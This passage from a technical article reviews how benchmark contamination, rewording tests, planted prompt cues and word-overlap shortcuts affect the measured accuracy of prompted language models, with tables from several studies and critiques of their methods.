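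Overfitting and shortcut learning are still different failures in prompted language models, but overfitting is much harder to measure. Computing the generalization gap requires accuracy on the training set, and a prompted model has no training set for the task. The memorization score is impractical because it would require pretraining many copies of the model with and without each example. The model may have learned a shortcut in its earlier training, or it may pick one up from the examples in the prompt.

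### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if some of its test items were in the model's training data. Contamination is the closest counterpart to overfitting, because the model may get an item right only by memorizing the answer. But outsiders seldom know what a language model was trained on. QQP has been public since 2017 and PAWS since 2019, so any recent model may have been trained on both, though even then it may not have memorized the labels.

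People who have the training data can search it for test items, but an exact search misses reworded copies. Arena, which runs a public ranking of language models, describes a method that finds the training items whose embeddings are most similar to a test item's, then uses a model such as GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a rewording. Arena reports that this works much better than existing methods.

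Without the training data, researchers can compare scores on public and new questions. Liang, Yu and colleagues, in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, make new tests every six months from recent research papers. The models have to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the next passage. For a public score P and a new score N in the same subject, their measure of overestimation is

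2(P − N) / (P + N)

A model with 80% on the public test and 60% on the new one gets 0.29. However, ordering shuffled sentences may be harder than answering the public questions. Miller and colleagues' new SQuAD questions matched the old ones more closely, so a drop on them was easier to interpret. Developers can also raise a public score without contamination by concentrating on the skills that benchmarks measure and neglecting others, which Liang and colleagues call biased overtraining.

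### Rewording a public benchmark

Researchers can also reword the public questions and see whether the model still gets them right. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD) to do this and applied it mainly to MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that has been public since 2020. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek 3, each wrote a version of MMLU that rewords the questions without changing their meaning or the answer options.

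Each tested model answers the original and the reworded questions. If b is the number it gets right only in the original wording and c the number it gets right only in the new wording, McNemar's test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Questions with the same result in both versions don't count. A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With b = 600 and c = 400, χ² is 40, but with b = 510 and c = 490 it is only 0.4. C-BOD reports overfitting whenever b is significantly larger than c.

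On the questions that Claude reworded, 22 of 27 open models did significantly worse. The average loss over all 27 was 2.15% of the answers they had originally got right. The abstract gives a higher figure, 2.75%, which leaves out the models without a significant loss. With DeepSeek's rewordings, 20 models did significantly worse and the average loss was 1.87%. The researchers also tested five OpenAI models on Claude's rewordings:

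| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Reworded accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.88 | 81.46 | 2.42 | 2.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.96 | 72.37 | 2.59 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.68 | 67.53 | 2.15 | 3.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.63 | 84.30 | 2.33 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.56 | 88.35 | 2.21 | 2.44 |

All five losses are significant, and MMLU was public years before OpenAI released any of these models. Some figures for the open models are less reliable. For example, Gemma-12B's accuracy rises from 68.71% to 68.77% in the published table, but the same row lists a loss of 320 correct answers.

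### Why scores fall after rewording

Cohen-Inger and colleagues say they are studying models' reliance on a benchmark's phrasing, which they distinguish from contamination. They call this reliance a form of overfitting, but it better fits the definition of a shortcut because it would also work on new questions in the same style. C-BOD can't distinguish it from contamination because rewording a question disrupts both the recall of a stored answer and the use of a familiar style.

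The new wording may also be worse. One MMLU question stops mid-sentence, saying that a man on trial "will most likely be found", and the answer options complete the sentence. The reworded version asks for "the most probable outcome" but keeps the same options, which no longer fit the wording. In a mathematics example, the original divides 7 by the reciprocal of an integer, while the rewording divides 7 by the integer itself. These are different equations, and as printed neither has a solution in whole numbers. The researchers checked their rewordings with a language model, which flagged 1–2% of them for correction, and had people review about a fifth of the MMLU questions. They still present both examples as signs of overfitting.

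If a share e of the rewordings are unanswerable and the model guesses among four options on those, a model with accuracy a loses e(a − 0.25). For GPT-5-mini, an e of only 3.4% would account for the whole drop. A model that is barely better than guessing would lose almost nothing, so unanswerable questions would also help to explain why more accurate models tended to lose more. Cohen-Inger and colleagues take that pattern as evidence that high scorers depend more on benchmark phrasing. Unanswerable questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o-mini lost more than GPT-5-mini despite being less accurate.

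To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could reword new questions of the same kind and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on the benchmark, as with the reworded training pairs. A reliance on the benchmark's style would affect both sets of questions and mostly cancel out. C-BOD doesn't include this comparison, and it could also miss contamination if the training data contained reworded copies of the benchmark questions, since the model might recognize the new wording too.

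Other studies of rewording have found mixed effects. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 56.7% on MMLU to 55.5% after controlled paraphrasing and 54.3% after uncontrolled paraphrasing. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 32.3% to 33.0% with both methods. The measured effect therefore depends on who or what does the rewording.

A small drop in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. On one dataset in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% with the original wording and averaged 73.7% across paraphrases. But it got every paraphrase right for only 58.5% of the questions, and at least one right for 85.7%. This means that for 27.2% of the questions, it was right with some wordings and wrong with others. If the model had memorized the original wording, we would expect it to score much lower on the paraphrases, so most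 of these changes seem to come from a more general instability.

*RoParQ* (2025) measures a model's sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of its accuracy across three paraphrases of each question. The standard deviation is zero whether the model gets all three right or all three wrong.

### Cues in the examples of a prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models would follow cues planted in prompts. Their prompts contained four labelled examples, and they added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one of the labels. They then added the same cue to test texts with a different label, so a model that relied on the cue would get every one wrong.

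The models were GPT-2 and OPT, which are several generations old. On SST-2, the film-review sentences, the largest OPT model's accuracy fell from 96.0% with an ordinary prompt to 62.3% when the added sentence was misleading. The larger GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 15.2%. The researchers also tested the altered prompts on unaltered texts and the ordinary prompts on altered texts. Accuracy changed by less than five points in nearly every case, so the large drops happened because the models had learned the association from the prompt, and neither the added sentence alone nor a general preference for one label can explain them.

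Prompted language models picked up the shortcut from very few examples. In prompts with eight examples, a cue in one example caused a larger drop in performance than a cue in four.

Relying on such a cue is a shortcut if the cue goes with the label throughout the source of the examples, and overfitting to the prompt if it does so only in the examples chosen. Such coincidences are common in small samples. In a prompt with two positive and two negative examples, a feature that is unrelated to the label and occurs in half of all texts has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in both examples of one label and neither of the other. With 20 independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is 93%. Developers can test for overfitting to a prompt by replacing its examples with others from the same source, which takes much less compute than retraining a classifier.

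Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on these cues, but the trend is uneven. The smaller GPT-2 scored only about 50% on SST-2 to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose. On product reviews, the added sentence lowered accuracy by 34.6 points for the largest OPT model and by 58.6 points for a model about a fifth of its size. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested BERT and several Llama models on subtler cues, such as a formal style or a mention of a country, and found that larger models weren't always more robust.

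### Word overlap in prompted models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested prompted models on cues that nobody had planted in the prompt, using HANS, an inference test in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs and on the HANS examples whose hypothesis only reuses words from the premise.

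| Model | Examples in prompt | Ordinary MNLI | HANS, cue-consistent | HANS, cue-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 83.9 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 61.7 | 93.3 | 38.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0 | 57.7 | 66.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 | 57.8 | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| ChatGLM3, 6 billion | 3 | 35.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

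Three random MNLI examples made Llama 2 behave almost exactly like an overlap rule on HANS. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, so it hadn't started answering "implies" to everything. Rajaee and colleagues found something similar when a few labelled examples biased BERT toward "implies". ChatGLM3's scores suggest the same shortcut, but its 35.6% accuracy on ordinary pairs is close to the 33% that a constant answer would get, so its answers may not have depended on the text at all.

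GPT-4 showed no sign of the shortcut on these examples. It did worse when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, scoring 95.8% on cue-consistent examples but 73.5% on cue-breaking ones with zero-shot prompts. HANS had been public since 2019, so contamination could have raised some of these scores.

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. With three worked examples, reasoning raised accuracy on the cue-breaking examples in the table from 38.7% to 75.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 3.6% to 66.2% for Llama 2. In zero-shot prompts, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0% to 94.0% when the hypothesis was a complete clause of the premise, but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of it.

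In another test, the researchers added a true but irrelevant statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The negation may have misled the model, but the correct labels are also open to dispute, because a careful reader could say that a premise about something else doesn't establish that green is not red.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

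BERT classifiers are discriminative, meaning they predict the label from the text. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the text is under each label, then chooses the label that makes the text most probable. Some researchers have suggested that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this.

Kasa and colleagues first used simulated data with one feature that depended on the label, a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and random noise. They compared a generative and a discriminative network with the same number and width of hidden layers, the same training data, optimizer and stopping rule, and almost the same number of parameters (17,410 and 18,440). The generative network's accuracy on its worst group was lower than the discriminative network's, and extra noise reduced it almost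 to chance. They explain that a generative classifier has to model everything about its input, including the cue, whereas a discriminative one can ignore whatever isn't needed for classification.

The text experiments were less controlled because BERT and GPT-2 differ in design, size and pretraining. The researchers trained both models to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, where the cues are mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. They also trained a version of GPT-2 that reads the comment and then predicts the label as the next word. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent. The first three sizes had no pretraining.

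| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, compares the text's probability under each label | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, predicts the label after the text | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

The small generative model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 of 0.833 are what a classifier would get by answering "not toxic" every time, if 88.6% of the comments are not toxic. Its score of zero therefore isn't evidence of a shortcut. At the larger sizes, comparing the two GPT-2 versions is more informative than comparing with BERT, because the GPT-2 versions share a network design. The version that predicts the label after the text did better at every size.

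A prompted model usually works this way too, so the poor results of the fully generative version don't imply that prompting encourages shortcuts. Kasa and colleagues trained their classifiers on the task, using one random seed for the text experiments, and caution that their conclusions may not apply to few-shot prompting.

### Software tests for prompts

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, adapted CheckList's approach to prompts. They state each test as a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input. If f is the edit, P(x) is the model's answer to x, and g is the expected change in the answer, the model passes when

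P(f(x)) = g(P(x))

For a synonym or a spelling mistake, g leaves the answer unchanged, and for a negation it reverses the answer. A model can pass by being consistently wrong, as with CheckList's invariance tests.

They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages, which the models had to label as positive, negative or neutral, and 50 yes-or-no questions. Both source datasets were on public websites by 2023, before either model was released. The models did worst on negated questions. In zero-shot prompts without background facts, GPT-4o passed 66% of these tests and Gemini passed 60%. When the prompt supplied the relevant facts, the rates were 84% and 64%. Adding examples to the prompt did not consistently help.

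Some of these failures may come from faults in the tests. One edit changes "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "Would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" The two questions have the same answer, but under the stated rule for negation the answer should reverse. The samples are also small. With 50 questions, a pass rate of 66% has a standard error of 6.7 points. The models' answers seem to have varied even without an edit, since GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy on the original questions ranged from 78% to 82% across the tests. Asking each unedited question twice would show how many answers change by chance.

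### Prompted models on paraphrase pairs

Published scores for prompted models are scarce on the task closest to duplicate detection. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model by current standards, on PAWS-X, a set of PAWS pairs from Wikipedia translated into several languages. PAWS-X became public about five years before Llama 3. Always answering "no" on PAWS-X scores 56%.

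The researchers tried different descriptions of a paraphrase in the prompt, with and without examples. They also tested the model on 167 simple pairs that are all paraphrases. The results are in percent.

| The prompt asks if the sentences are | Examples in prompt | Accuracy on PAWS-X | True paraphrases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | no | 55.3 | 9.0 |
| "semantically equivalent" | no | 59.3 | 34.7 |
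| "expressing the same content" | no | 61.9 | 35.3 |
| "paraphrases" | yes | 61.0 | 29.9 |
| "semantically equivalent" | yes | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| "expressing the same content" | yes | 66.8 | 50.9 |

The prompts that did better on PAWS-X mostly missed more of the true paraphrases, so some of the improvement probably came from answering "no" more often rather than from noticing what the swapped words changed. The prompt also partly determines what counts as a correct answer. A person might accept a pair of sentences when asked whether they are paraphrases, but reject the same pair when asked whether they are "semantically equivalent".

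XLM-R, a smaller model fine-tuned on English PAWS pairs, scored 84.8% on PAWS-X. But it labelled 32.4% of the non-paraphrases from SNLI as paraphrases, while Llama 3 mislabelled between 0.5% and 7.3% of them, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning had taught XLM-R to classify PAWS pairs without making it better at identifying paraphrases in general.

Deng's linear classifiers could separate most PAWS pairs using the internal representations of recent language models, so a model may represent a difference in meaning that its answer to a prompt doesn't reflect. Llama 3's low scores therefore don't prove that it lacked information about the difference between the sentences.
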